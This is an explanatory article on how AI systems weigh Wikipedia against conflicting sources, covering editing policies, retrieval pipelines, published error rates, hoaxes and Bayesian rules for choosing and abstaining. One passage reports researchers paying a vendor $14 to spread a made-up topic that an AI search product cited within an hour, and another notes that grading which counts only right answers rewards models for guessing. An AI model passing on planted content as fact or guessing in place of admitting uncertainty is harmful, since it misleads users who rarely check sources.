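# How AI systems should weigh Wikipedia and other crowd-edited references against conflicting sources

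## What a crowd-edited reference is and how AI systems come to rely on it

A crowd-edited reference is a reference work that volunteers write and can change at any time. The main example is Wikipedia, which started in 2001 and has editions in more than 300 languages. Its sister projects, such as the dictionary Wiktionary, work the same way, as do many smaller wikis. AI systems draw on these works when developers train models on their text and when a search tool fetches a page to answer a question. When that text disagrees with a court ruling, a newspaper or what the model learned in training, the system has to decide which one to follow, how firmly, and what to tell the user.

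The English Wikipedia lists two founders, Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026), a story from the news agency AFP, calls Wales "co-founder" in its headline and opening sentence but "the founder" some paragraphs later. A system that retrieves both pages for the question "Who founded Wikipedia?" could answer with one name or two. The type of source doesn't settle the question, because a news agency employs professional editors but reporters can still write loosely, and Wikipedia is describing itself, which is a reason for some care. The story's wording is more helpful, since "the founder" comes after two uses of "co-founder" and is probably a shortened second mention, not a rival claim. The system should give both names and doesn't need to mention the discrepancy. If the story had reported Wales denying that Sanger co-founded the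 site, there would be a real dispute with an interested party on one side, and the system should tell the user about it in a sentence.

### How Wikipedia's editors decide what to print

Older encyclopedias got their authority from publishers, academies and named experts. Sahut and Tricot (2017), in *Wikipedia*, point out that Wikipedia began without institutions or known experts behind it. They also describe experiments in which readers found articles less credible under Wikipedia's name than under Britannica's because of reputation rather than quality. In place of expert authority, Wikipedia has rules about sources, including its three core content policies: verifiability, no original research, and neutral point of view.

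Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, lets editors add a statement only if a reliable source has already published it, even if they are sure it is true. An older, blunter wording made the threshold for inclusion "verifiability, not truth". Someone who watched an event happen therefore cannot correct the article from memory. Academic journals, university textbooks, respected publishers and mainstream newspapers count as reliable, but personal websites, forum posts and other open wikis mostly don't. Whoever adds or restores a statement must provide the source.

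The policy requires editors to supply a footnote only for quotations, contentious material about living people, and anything that somebody has challenged or probably will. "The capital of France is Paris" doesn't need one. A missing footnote is therefore only weak evidence against an ordinary fact, but it is a good reason to check other sources when the claim is a surprising one about a living politician.

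Wikipedia's ban on original research keeps editors from publishing their own analysis or combining two well-sourced statements into a conclusion that neither source draws. The same policy sorts sources by their distance from the facts. A primary source is a document from those directly involved, such as a court ruling, company filing, dataset or first-hand statement. A secondary source, such as a news article or history book, reports or analyses primary sources. Encyclopedias, which summarize both, are tertiary. Unusually, the policy also treats breaking news stories as primary sources.

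Wikipedia articles are supposed to rest mainly on secondary sources. Editors may use a primary source only for plain descriptive statements that any educated reader could check against it, so an article can lag behind a new ruling until someone else has explained what the ruling means. Yet under the same policy, a primary document is usually a better source on its own contents than anyone else's summary. An AI system isn't bound by these rules, so it can read the ruling and the dataset and draw the comparison that a Wikipedia editor has to leave out. But it also risks misreading a document with no specialist there to catch the mistake, which the rule on primary sources is meant to prevent.

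When reliable sources disagree, neutrality requires editors to describe every significant view without endorsing one, attribute each to whoever holds it, and give each space roughly in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Editors may leave out the views of tiny minorities. An article can therefore deliberately include two incompatible casualty figures. If an AI system repeats one of them without its attribution, it makes a claim that the editors didn't make.

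Wikipedia also forbids its editors to cite Wikipedia. The verifiability policy rules out its articles as sources for other articles, along with sites that mirror them and publications that rely on them. Wikipedia's explanatory essay *Wikipedia is not a reliable source* gives the reasons. Anyone can edit a page, so its text at a given moment may be vandalism, unfinished work or wrong. Errors can go unnoticed for anything from hours to years, and a later editor may undo a correction. The essay concerns only the practice of citing one article in another, which would make the encyclopedia its own evidence. It gives no error rate and lacks the standing of a policy, so it does not justify dismissing the site altogether. For anyone building an AI system, the verifiability policy's instruction is more useful, which is to open the sources that the article cites, confirm that they support the statement,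 and then use them directly.

Every article also has a public record of how it was written. The revision history lists every edit with a timestamp, including reverts, which restore an earlier version of the page. Anyone can use it to find out when a sentence appeared and which account added it. Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue over what it should contain. Editors place warning tags in the text, such as "citation needed" after an unsourced sentence, or "failed verification" where somebody checked the cited source and did not find the claim. Other tags mark a whole article or section as disputed. Wikipedia's protection policy has several levels of restriction on who can edit. Semi-protection blocks unregistered users and accounts that are not yet confirmed, extended confirmed protection requires an account at least 30 days old with more than 500 edits, and full protection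 allows only administrators to edit. Most AI systems read plain-text copies of articles, which usually lose nearly all of this information.

### Four routes from the page to the answer

Model memory is what a model can state without retrieved text. Research papers call it parametric knowledge because training stores it in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from both its memory and documents fetched for the question. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps in commercial AI search. Software rewrites the user's question into search queries, and a search engine returns candidate pages. A reranker then scores those pages for relevance and credibility. Finally, a language model writes an answer from the selected passages and attaches links. In a search agent,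 the model chooses the queries, opens pages and decides whether to search again.

If the reranker discards the news report and keeps the Wikipedia article, the language model never receives the conflicting information. An answer that looks like misplaced trust in Wikipedia may therefore result from this earlier filtering.

Suppose an editor deletes Sanger's name from the sentence that credits Wales and Sanger with founding Wikipedia, and another editor restores it an hour later. Whether a user of an AI system ever sees the version without Sanger depends on how the system gets the sentence from Wikipedia.

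A *training snapshot* is a copy of a reference saved at one moment and used to train a model. Developers release the model some months later, and people may use it for a year or more, so the text behind an answer can be months to years old. A correction made after the snapshot can enter the model only through further training on a later copy, although a system that also searches can override what the model learned. Figures for how much Wikipedia goes into training are poor. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) puts it at 3% to 5% of ChatGPT's training data, but that repeats an estimate from 2023, and it probably understates how widely any one Wikipedia sentence appears in the data, since mirrors and quoting pages carry the same words.

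*Search index or cache.* A search engine works from the copy of a page that its crawler (the program that visits and saves pages) last saved. That copy may be minutes or many days old, and it won't include a correction until the crawler returns. Liu and colleagues measured a similar delay, but for new posts on publishing platforms rather than Wikipedia edits. Among the AI-search products that cited their posts, the first citation took between 24 hours and more than five days. In a separate trial, they paid a marketing vendor $14 to spread a made-up research topic, and one product cited a vendor's page within an hour. Crawlers probably return to a busy site like Wikipedia sooner than to an obscure blog.

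A little arithmetic shows what a stored copy does to a short-lived error. Say the crawler returns every *T* hours, at times unrelated to the edits, and the false version stands for *h* hours, with *h* smaller than *T*. The crawler catches the false version with probability *h/T*. If it does, the index keeps that version for *T* hours. The expected time that the index holds the error is therefore

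(*h/T*) × *T* = *h*,

exactly as long as the error stood on Wikipedia itself. With an error of one hour and a visit every 48 hours, the index misses the error 47 times out of 48, and the remaining time it holds the false sentence for two days, nearly all of them after the correction. So a stored copy doesn't lengthen exposure on average. It swaps a brief exposure that is certain for a long one that is rare. The same reasoning covers training snapshots, with *T* in months. The assumption about timing is the weak point, because a big news event can draw vandals, crawlers and curious users to a page in the same hour.

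*Live page fetch.* The tool downloads the article while the user waits. The text is usually seconds or minutes old, so the correction reaches the next person who asks, but everyone who asks between noon and one gets the false version. A system with live access can also open the revision history and find that Sanger's name disappeared twenty minutes ago. Live access is not guaranteed. Wales told AFP, in Kitson's account, that AI companies' bots were "hammering us with millions of requests" and that Wikipedia had started to block the ones that misbehave. A blocked system has to fall back on stored copies. Some fetch tools also return a cached page without flagging it, so a builder should record when the copy was made, not just when the tool ran.

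*Derived databases.* Wikidata, another sister project, stores facts as short machine-readable statements. For example, it records who founded Wikipedia using the item "Wikipedia", the property "founded by" and one value for each founder. Volunteers edit it separately from the articles. Search engines draw on Wikipedia, Wikidata and other databases for their knowledge panels, the boxes of facts that appear beside search results. Wikidata's own pages are live, but a panel or a downloaded copy is only as current as its last import. The deletion at noon might never reach Wikidata, because nobody edited the entry there. But if an import had copied the one-name version, restoring the sentence in the article would not correct the database, which would need a second edit or a fresh import. A panel also tends to omit any footnote or attribution that an editor has put beside the value.

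An assistant can therefore encounter the same sentence in its memory, a search result, a live page and a database entry, each of a different age. These four copies count as one source, even if they agree.

### How often AI assistants cite Wikipedia

In recent audits, Wikipedia accounted for roughly 3% to 5% of the links that AI assistants displayed, often more than any other single site. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 15.2% of the citations that went to the top 25 sites, or about 3.6% of all citations. Answers with citations had nine links on average, so there was about one Wikipedia link for every three such answers. Žatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, found a similar share in answers about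 66 brands. Wikipedia received 5,800 of 131,514 citations (4.4%), twice as many as YouTube in second place, and it led in 11 of the 12 languages.

Wikipedia is not the most cited site on every assistant. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions on products, technical documentation, news and opinion to ten assistants. Wikipedia came first on ChatGPT, with 3.2% of citations, but Reddit came first on Google AI and Grok, and YouTube on Perplexity. On the Chinese assistant Wenxin, the top site was the publishing platform Baijiahao, with 20.0%.

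These shares vary widely with the questions and the settings. In the sample behind *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to brands' own websites, and Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. In Žatuchin's data, however, Perplexity supplied more than two thirds of all citations. A builder who wants to know how much a product relies on Wikipedia will have to count the Wikipedia links in that product's answers to its own users.

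Displayed links also don't show all of Wikipedia's influence. Žatuchin notes that a system can retrieve a page without citing it, write from the model's memory, or attach citations after it has selected an answer. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 8.8% of answers had no citation, and some of those presumably came from memory that Wikipedia helped to form.

Users rarely check the sources behind an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources in Google's AI summaries, close to their 17% share of ordinary results. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. If the system has chosen the wrong source, few users will find out by opening the link.

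### Three kinds of conflict

A knowledge conflict is a case where two retrieved texts, or a retrieved text and model memory, give incompatible answers. A crowd-edited reference gets into three kinds:

- It can disagree with a primary document or a news report, as in the question of who founded Wikipedia. The other text has its own author and often its own evidence, so the system can ask which of the two was closer to the facts and which is more recent.
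- It can disagree with another page of the same reference: the English article with the French one, an article with its Wikidata entry, or today's text with last week's. Both sides come from volunteers under broadly similar rules, so the name on the page is little help, and the system has to compare the citations and the revision histories.
- It can disagree with model memory. An article names a company's new chief executive and the model recalls the previous one. The model usually cannot say where or when it learned the name, and it may have learned it from an older snapshot of the very article that now contradicts it.

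## How often the reference is wrong, and on which subjects

To settle any of these conflicts, a system needs a prior for the Wikipedia page: the probability that its statement is right before anyone looks at the details of the case. Published figures for how much of Wikipedia is "wrong" run from 0.3% to more than 25%. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted:

- *False statements* don't match the facts. The prior is about these.
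- *Contradicted statements* conflict with something in another article, which may be the one that is wrong.
- *Unsupported statements* carry a citation to a source that doesn't contain them. They may still be true.
- *Omissions* are facts that the article leaves out. An article can have large gaps and be correct in every sentence.

Counting false statements takes the most work, because someone has to use sources outside Wikipedia to establish whether each statement is true. The largest recent studies instead measure contradictions or whether citations support the claims.

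### Contradictions between articles

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool that takes a short statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that conflicts with it. A language model chooses the searches, distinguishes people and places that share a name, and scores the likelihood of a contradiction from 0 to 1. A person then reviews what the tool flags.

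The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia saved on November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and manual checking confirmed 23 as contradictions. An estimated 3.3% of all facts are therefore contradictions, plus or minus 1.7 points at 99% confidence, or between 38 million and 122 million statements. This estimate is a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. It probably missed some here, since it classified only 69% of facts correctly on a separate test with human labels.

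The team also collected 331 confirmed contradictions from a list of 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. More than half (54.7%) involved numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. One table of the dukes of Châtellerault dated the title to the year of the first duke's birth, 23 years too early. Contradictions are easiest to catch in numbers, so this breakdown doesn't prove that editors get numbers wrong more often than names.

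A contradiction rate can be higher or lower than the error rate. When two articles give different years, the sampled fact may be the correct one. Some contradictions involve no mistake at all, and 10.6% of the 331 came from different definitions of a term. But a false statement that no other article touches will never show up as a contradiction, and neither will one that editors have copied faithfully into five articles. Let *c* be the share of facts that another article contradicts, *q* the share of those that are themselves false, and *u* the share of false facts among all the others. The error rate is then

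*c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *u*.

CLAIRE estimates *c* at about 0.033. If the sampled fact is the wrong one half the time, the first term is about 1.6%. The study does not estimate *u*, which applies to the other 96.7% of facts. If we guess that *u* is 1%, the total is about 2.6%.

Semnani and colleagues also give figures by subject: 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. These figures probably include flags that nobody had confirmed as contradictions. The appendix describes them as a distribution of "potentially inconsistent claims", and even mathematics, the paper's example of a reliable subject, is above the overall rate of 3.3%. In the main sample, about half of the flags were false alarms. The ranking is plausible, since historians revise dates and casualty figures more often than mathematicians revise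 theorems, but a builder shouldn't use these percentages as error rates.

Contradictions in Wikipedia also get into the datasets researchers use to test AI systems. FEVEROUS is a standard fact-checking dataset whose labels record whether Wikipedia supports or refutes each claim. Of the claims labeled as supported, 7.3% (plus or minus 0.5 points) conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. For AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have a single answer, the figure is 4.0% (plus or minus 1.1 points). A model that answers from a conflicting article is marked wrong, even if that article is correct.

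### Comparisons with expert-written works

The best-known attempt to count errors directly is *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005), a news investigation by the journal *Nature*. Its staff chose 50 scientific topics, sent the Wikipedia and Britannica website articles on each to an expert without revealing which was which, and got 42 usable reviews. The experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. The worst pair of articles was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, with 19 problems in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Some were minor, such as describing him as the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th.

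Britannica demanded a retraction, objecting that Nature had sometimes sent reviewers excerpts, had taken some text from Britannica's yearbook and student encyclopedia, and hadn't checked the reviewers' criticisms. Nature (2006) conceded all three points but replied that it had treated both encyclopedias alike, and that reviewers who didn't know which one they were reading couldn't have favored either. This defends the comparison better than it defends the totals, which would both be too high if some of the criticisms were mistaken. The totals also mix false statements with omissions, and nobody divided them by the number of statements in each article, so they aren't error rates. They describe Wikipedia as it was four years after its founding.

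Medicine has the most detailed later studies. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues, 2014) checked German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs, picked at random from the 300 that medical students in Munich have to learn, against facts that appeared in both of two standard German textbooks. The articles covered 83.8% of these facts, and 99.7% of their statements about them were correct. Coverage fell to 68.0% for pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs and removes a drug. A comparison of English Wikipedia with two English-language textbooks, using 50 drugs, found similar accuracy and 93.1% coverage.

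The 99.7% is probably close to the best that Wikipedia can do, because these drugs are widely used and the average German article had 263 edits by 143 editors. The method also tested only facts that two textbooks agreed on, so it would have missed a false claim about something neither book mentions.

Omissions matter more in this field. Kräenbring and colleagues describe an earlier test by Clauson and colleagues, in which the drug database Medscape had answers to 82.5% of the questions and Wikipedia had answers to 40%. Part of that gap is deliberate, because Wikipedia's style guide discourages editors from giving detailed dosages. Missing safety warnings are harder to excuse. A 2014 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* looked at Wikipedia's pages on 22 prescription drugs that had new warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration. Editors had updated 41% of the pages within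 two weeks, but 36% still lacked the warning more than a year later. An assistant that finds no warning on a drug's Wikipedia page therefore can't conclude that none exists.

A 2014 study by Hasty and colleagues seems to contradict the good results on drugs. They compared Wikipedia's articles on the ten costliest medical conditions in the United States, as printed on April 25, 2012, with peer-reviewed literature. Scientific American reported that nine of the ten articles, all but the one on concussion, contained incorrect information, and called Wikipedia "shockingly wrong". The researchers were more careful. In a passage quoted in eWeek's *Wikipedia Articles on Medical Conditions Riddled With Errors*, they describe assertions "inconsistent with peer-reviewed sources" and say only that "it can be argued" that these are errors. Critics objected in a letter, *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical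 Literature*, that the reviewers had chosen their own comparison articles. In another letter with the same title, Chen noted that nobody had tested the accuracy of the peer-reviewed articles.

Even if every inconsistency were a real error, finding errors in nine out of ten articles is about what one would expect if the articles are long and only around 1% of their statements are wrong. If an article makes 200 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

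The evidence on other subjects is older and more limited. In a 2008 comparison in *Reference Services Review*, nine Wikipedia articles on historical topics were 80% accurate, against 95% to 96% for Britannica and two specialist works. But the historian Roy Rosenzweig, who compared 25 biographies of Americans with other reference works in 2006, found Wikipedia surprisingly accurate on names, dates and events. Nine articles are too few to establish how accurate Wikipedia is on history, but the 2008 result is a reason to be more careful with history than with pharmacology. In politics, Adam Brown (2011) examined thousands of articles on candidates, elections and officeholders and found them mostly accurate but with many omissions. George Bragues found no errors in the articles on seven major philosophers, although they covered only 52% of the themes that four philosophy reference works had in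 common.

### Whether the citations support the text

An AI system can check a Wikipedia article by opening its footnotes. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,485 English biographies in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*. The biographies' subjects came from earlier research on automated fact-checking and varied in nationality and fame, so they aren't a random sample. The researchers split sentences into single claims and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether the source supported each one. In the body of the articles, 26.5% of claims had no support in the cited pages that the researchers could open. In the opening summaries, which usually have no footnotes of their own, 19.3% of claims had no support in the body of the same article.

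Many of the unsupported claims are probably true. The summaries often contain a birth date or birthplace that appears nowhere else in the article. Many biographies rely on books and paywalled articles, which the researchers couldn't check. Editors also often put one footnote at the end of a paragraph to cover several sentences, so an automated check can match a claim to the wrong source. The judgments are also uncertain. In a trial of 160 claims, agreement between two human raters was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A system that opens a footnote and doesn't find the claim has only weak evidence that the claim is false, because this happens often.

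Scientific papers also misreport their sources. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites an earlier manual check in which 25.4% of citations misreported their source and 11.9% contained major errors. The methods differ too much to rank Wikipedia against journals, but citations in journal articles need checking too.

Wikipedia's warning tags mark only some of its unsourced claims. According to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026), more than 550,000 English articles had at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. About six edits arrive every second, too many for volunteers to tag every unsourced claim promptly, so a page without tags may not have been checked.

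A citation can also support a sentence that is wrong. Journals retract papers after finding fraud or serious mistakes, and a Wikipedia article may go on citing them. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that editors had not yet corrected 32.9% of the citations that needed either removal or a note about the retraction. A system that only compares the sentence with the paper would miss the problem, so for scientific claims it should also check whether the journal has retracted the paper.

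### Text that AI has written or translated

Since late 2022, some of Wikipedia's new text has come from chatbots. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, mostly through university courses, examined its own participants' work in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). It ran all 3,078 new articles from its programs since 2022 through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month checking those articles against their sources.

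Over two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, usually because the cited source was real and relevant but didn't contain the claim. Only 7% cited sources that didn't exist. A system that checks only whether a cited source exists would miss most of these failures.

The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because the staff report no matching check of articles that Pangram had passed. The biographies in the study by Walden and colleagues had about 66 checked claims each. With 26.5% of claims unsupported, nearly every biography would contain at least one failure. Wiki Education's reviewers presumably used a more lenient standard than an automated check, but having at least one failure still doesn't distinguish AI text from ordinary Wikipedia text very well. Wiki Education's finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles is more telling, because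 that failure rate is far higher than the one in the biographies.

Wiki Education's July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), says that text flagged by Pangram has a strong likelihood of failing verification, but it again gives no rate for unflagged text. Wiki Education also can't tell how much AI text Pangram misses. The flagged share of what its students add peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. English Wikipedia banned text from chatbots in March 2026, but the ban doesn't remove text already there, so the sources for sentences added between late 2022 and early 2026 deserve a closer check. An article's revision history shows when a sentence was added.

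The March ban still allows AI-assisted translation, which causes its own errors. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays translators to translate articles using language models. A draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a book page that doesn't mention the family. An article on the 1879 French Senate election gained paragraphs whose cited sources were unrelated to the text. Other translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

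Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who found some of these problems, checked the first few translations on a list instead of looking for bad ones. This suggests the problem is common, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate. Wikipedia's editors decided to block any of the group's translators who fail verification again after four warnings in six months. The association told 404 Media that its process already includes human review and that it is adding a check by a second language model. An easier remedy for an AI system is to read the original article and its sources when the revision history shows that an article is a translation.

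### Small editions, obscure articles and hoaxes

Translation matters most in smaller language editions, which have fewer volunteers to check it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies WikiVault, an AI tool that Korean Wikipedia's editors use mainly to translate English articles. Only 55 people used it in its first ten months, but they used it to produce 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of added content in that period. Editors couldn't review the new text fast enough and eventually limited the tool's use.

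Song and colleagues found that the tool carried over English Wikipedia's choices about what to include and how to present it, though they didn't measure errors. So if a Korean article and its English counterpart agree, the system may have only one source in two languages. WikiVault tags its edits in the revision history, so a system can check for them.

There is little direct evidence that smaller editions contain more false statements. The drug study found German and English Wikipedia about equally accurate. They differed only in coverage, and part of that difference may come from the different textbooks and drugs used for each language. German is also one of the larger editions, so the study is weak evidence about small ones. It is reasonable to put less trust in an edition with a few dozen regular editors, but this is a judgment rather than a measured result.

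Obscure articles pose a similar problem. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, reports that an article's quality is related to how many people view it. On contentious topics, articles also tend to be better when their editors are more politically divided. "Quality" here includes completeness, writing and references, so it isn't an error rate. But an article with few readers has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

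Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied the extreme case, hoax articles about invented subjects. They collected 21,218 that English Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Editors flagged 90% within an hour of an editor's first check of the new page and 92% within a day, but 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. So editors catch most hoaxes on the first day, and each later day that an article survives adds much less reassurance. These figures are probably too optimistic, because they leave out hoaxes that nobody had found.

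The article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented event, held Wikipedia's official "good article" rating for about five years before it was exposed in 2012. At least one nonfiction book presented "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal Australian god, as real before editors exposed the hoax in 2015. Hoaxes with more daily readers tended to be discovered sooner, but the relationship was weak, and 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each.

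Reading an article closely doesn't help much to spot a hoax. Kumar and colleagues asked people to pick the hoax from a pair of articles, one real and one fake, without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to trust good formatting. Long-lived hoaxes were also, on average, nearly twice as long as real articles. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), which collected 311 hoaxes, found them very similar in style to real articles.

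A computer program that used evidence from outside the page, including the creator's earlier edits and how often other articles had mentioned the subject before the page existed, got 86% of the same pairs right. Most real articles came from established editors, while hoaxes tended to come from accounts registered for the purpose. An AI system with live access can look up both the creator's edits and the earlier mentions.

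### Setting and adjusting the prior

For an ordinary fact in a well-read English article, a prior of 97% to 99% that the fact is correct is reasonable. That range is a judgment, because the 99.7% for drugs is too high for most subjects, the 80% for history is based on nine articles, and the 2% to 3% error rate suggested by the contradiction study depends on a guess. The prior applies before the system knows that another source disagrees. The disagreement is also evidence, and the formula for combining it with the prior comes next.

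In the table, "measured" means that a study has data on the feature, and the table gives the outcome it measured. None of these studies shows how many points a feature should move the prior, so the sizes of the adjustments are all judgment.

| What the system finds | Change to the prior | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook fact about a common drug | Raise slightly | Measured for accuracy: 99.7% correct (Kräenbring and colleagues) |
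| A historical claim | Lower slightly | Judgment, from small or unconfirmed samples |
| An exact date, age or count | Lower slightly | Judgment; numbers make up 54.7% of known contradictions (Semnani and colleagues) |
| Another Wikipedia article contradicts it | Lower sharply, until the system has checked both articles' sources | Judgment |
| The cited source contains the claim | Raise, unless the source is a retracted paper | Judgment |
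| The cited source doesn't contain the claim | Lower somewhat | Judgment; the failure is common (Walden and colleagues), but nobody measured how often such claims are false |
| A detector flags the text as AI-written | Lower, and open the source | Measured for citation support, without a comparison group (Wiki Education) |
| The article is an AI-assisted translation | Lower, and read the original | Judgment, from an editor's spot-check |
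| A new account created the article | Lower | Measured for hoaxes (Kumar and colleagues) |
| Few other articles mentioned the subject before the page existed | Lower | Measured for hoaxes (Kumar and colleagues) |
| The article is less than a day old | Lower | Measured for hoaxes (Kumar and colleagues) |
| The article has many readers | Raise slightly | Measured for overall quality, not for errors |
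| The article belongs to a small language edition | Lower slightly | Judgment |
| The article is long and well formatted | No change | Measured for hoaxes (Kumar and colleagues; *Hoaxpedia*) |
| The article doesn't mention the fact at all | No change; look elsewhere | Measured for drugs: omissions are far more common than errors (Kräenbring and colleagues) |

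## Choosing between two sources that disagree

Suppose a Wikipedia article says a bridge opened in 1932 and a newspaper says 1934. Suppose also that such articles are right about facts like this 95% of the time, and the newspaper 80% of the time. Before comparing the two, a system could give the article's date a 95% chance of being right. The disagreement lowers that chance, because it rules out the most common case, in which both sources are right.

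Three cases remain. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, the probability of each case is a simple product:

| | Ordinary article (95%) | Article after a fresh, unsourced edit (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Article right, newspaper wrong | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, or 79% | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 17% |
| Newspaper right, article wrong | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 17% | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, or 67% |
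| Both wrong | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 4% | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 17% |

Dividing each product by its column's total (0.24 and 0.60) gives the percentages. The newspaper is usually right, but it gets only 17% in the first column because most of its disagreements with a more accurate source are its own mistakes. In the last column, a new account changed the year an hour ago without giving a source. If edits like that are right half the time, the system should switch to the newspaper.

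In general, if the article is right with probability *a* and the other source with probability *s*, the chance that the article is right once they disagree is

*a* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *a* × *s*).

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is often easier to use with odds, and a prior of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the article is right, the newspaper contradicts it only by being wrong, which happens 20% of the time. If the article is wrong, the newspaper nearly always contradicts it, since agreement would require the same mistake. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.20, and 19 × 0.20 gives odds of 3.8 to 1, or about a 79% probability that the article is right.

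Each further check multiplies the odds again. Say the system opens the article's footnote and doesn't find the date. Walden and colleagues found an overall rate of 26.5% for such failures. If that rate holds for true claims and the rate for false ones is 80% (a guess), the likelihood ratio would be about 0.33, and the odds would fall from 3.8:1 to about 1.3:1, a probability of 56%. This works only if each check adds new information. A system that has already cut the prior to 50% because an edit had no source shouldn't cut it again for the missing footnote.

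Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, extend the rule to any number of independent sources. A source with accuracy *A* gives its answer a weight of *n* × *A* / (1 − *A*), where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. They multiply the weights of sources that agree, and each answer's share of the total is its probability. In their example, three sources name three different employers for one researcher, so a simple vote is tied. With accuracies of 97%, 60% and 40%, the first source's answer gets about 90%. A source with an accuracy of 100% would have infinite weight, and no evidence could overrule it, so a builder shouldn't give any source that figure.

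Dong and colleagues treat any two answers that don't match exactly as different, but "1,204 dead" and "about 1,200 dead" are compatible. Two different population figures may also both be right if they describe different years. On a yes-or-no question, two sources that disagree can't both be wrong, so the 79%, 17% and 4% become 83%, 17% and zero. If the newspaper copied its date from an older version of the article, the two aren't independent and the calculation doesn't apply.

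The formula also assumes that all of a source's possible mistakes are equally likely. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) drops that assumption, so an answer counts for less if it is a mistake the source often makes. For example, a date two years later than the article's is weak evidence if it comes from a newspaper that regularly confuses a bridge's opening with its official inauguration.

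### When to commit and when to abstain

A system that abstains declines to commit to one answer, but it can still give both dates and name their sources. Whether 79% is high enough to commit depends on how bad a mistake would be. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of models' factual knowledge, scores a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Under this scoring, committing to an answer that is right with probability *q* averages *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. This is positive when *q* is above one half, so the system should commit above that threshold and abstain below it.

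If a wrong answer costs *k* points instead of one, the average is *q* − *k*(1 − *q*), and the threshold rises to *k* / (*k* + 1). *Answer or Abstain* (2026) connects this rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should decline to decide. Applied to the bridge, it gives:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Commit above | Ordinary article (79%) | Newspaper, after the fresh edit (67%) |
|---|---|---|---|
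| 1 | 50% | Commit | Commit |
| 3 | 75% | Commit | Abstain |
| 4 | 80% | Abstain | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | Abstain | Abstain |

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a wrong-answer penalty of 4 to score commercial retrieval products. A trivia app could use 1, while an assistant that answers questions about drug doses needs a much higher penalty. Abstaining also carries a penalty when the user has to do the research instead. If that penalty is *c* points and the penalty for a wrong answer is *k*, the confidence threshold for answering falls to (*k* − *c*) / (*k* + 1).

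Many tests count only right answers, which sets *k* to zero, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such grading rewards models for guessing. Their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions. It lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.

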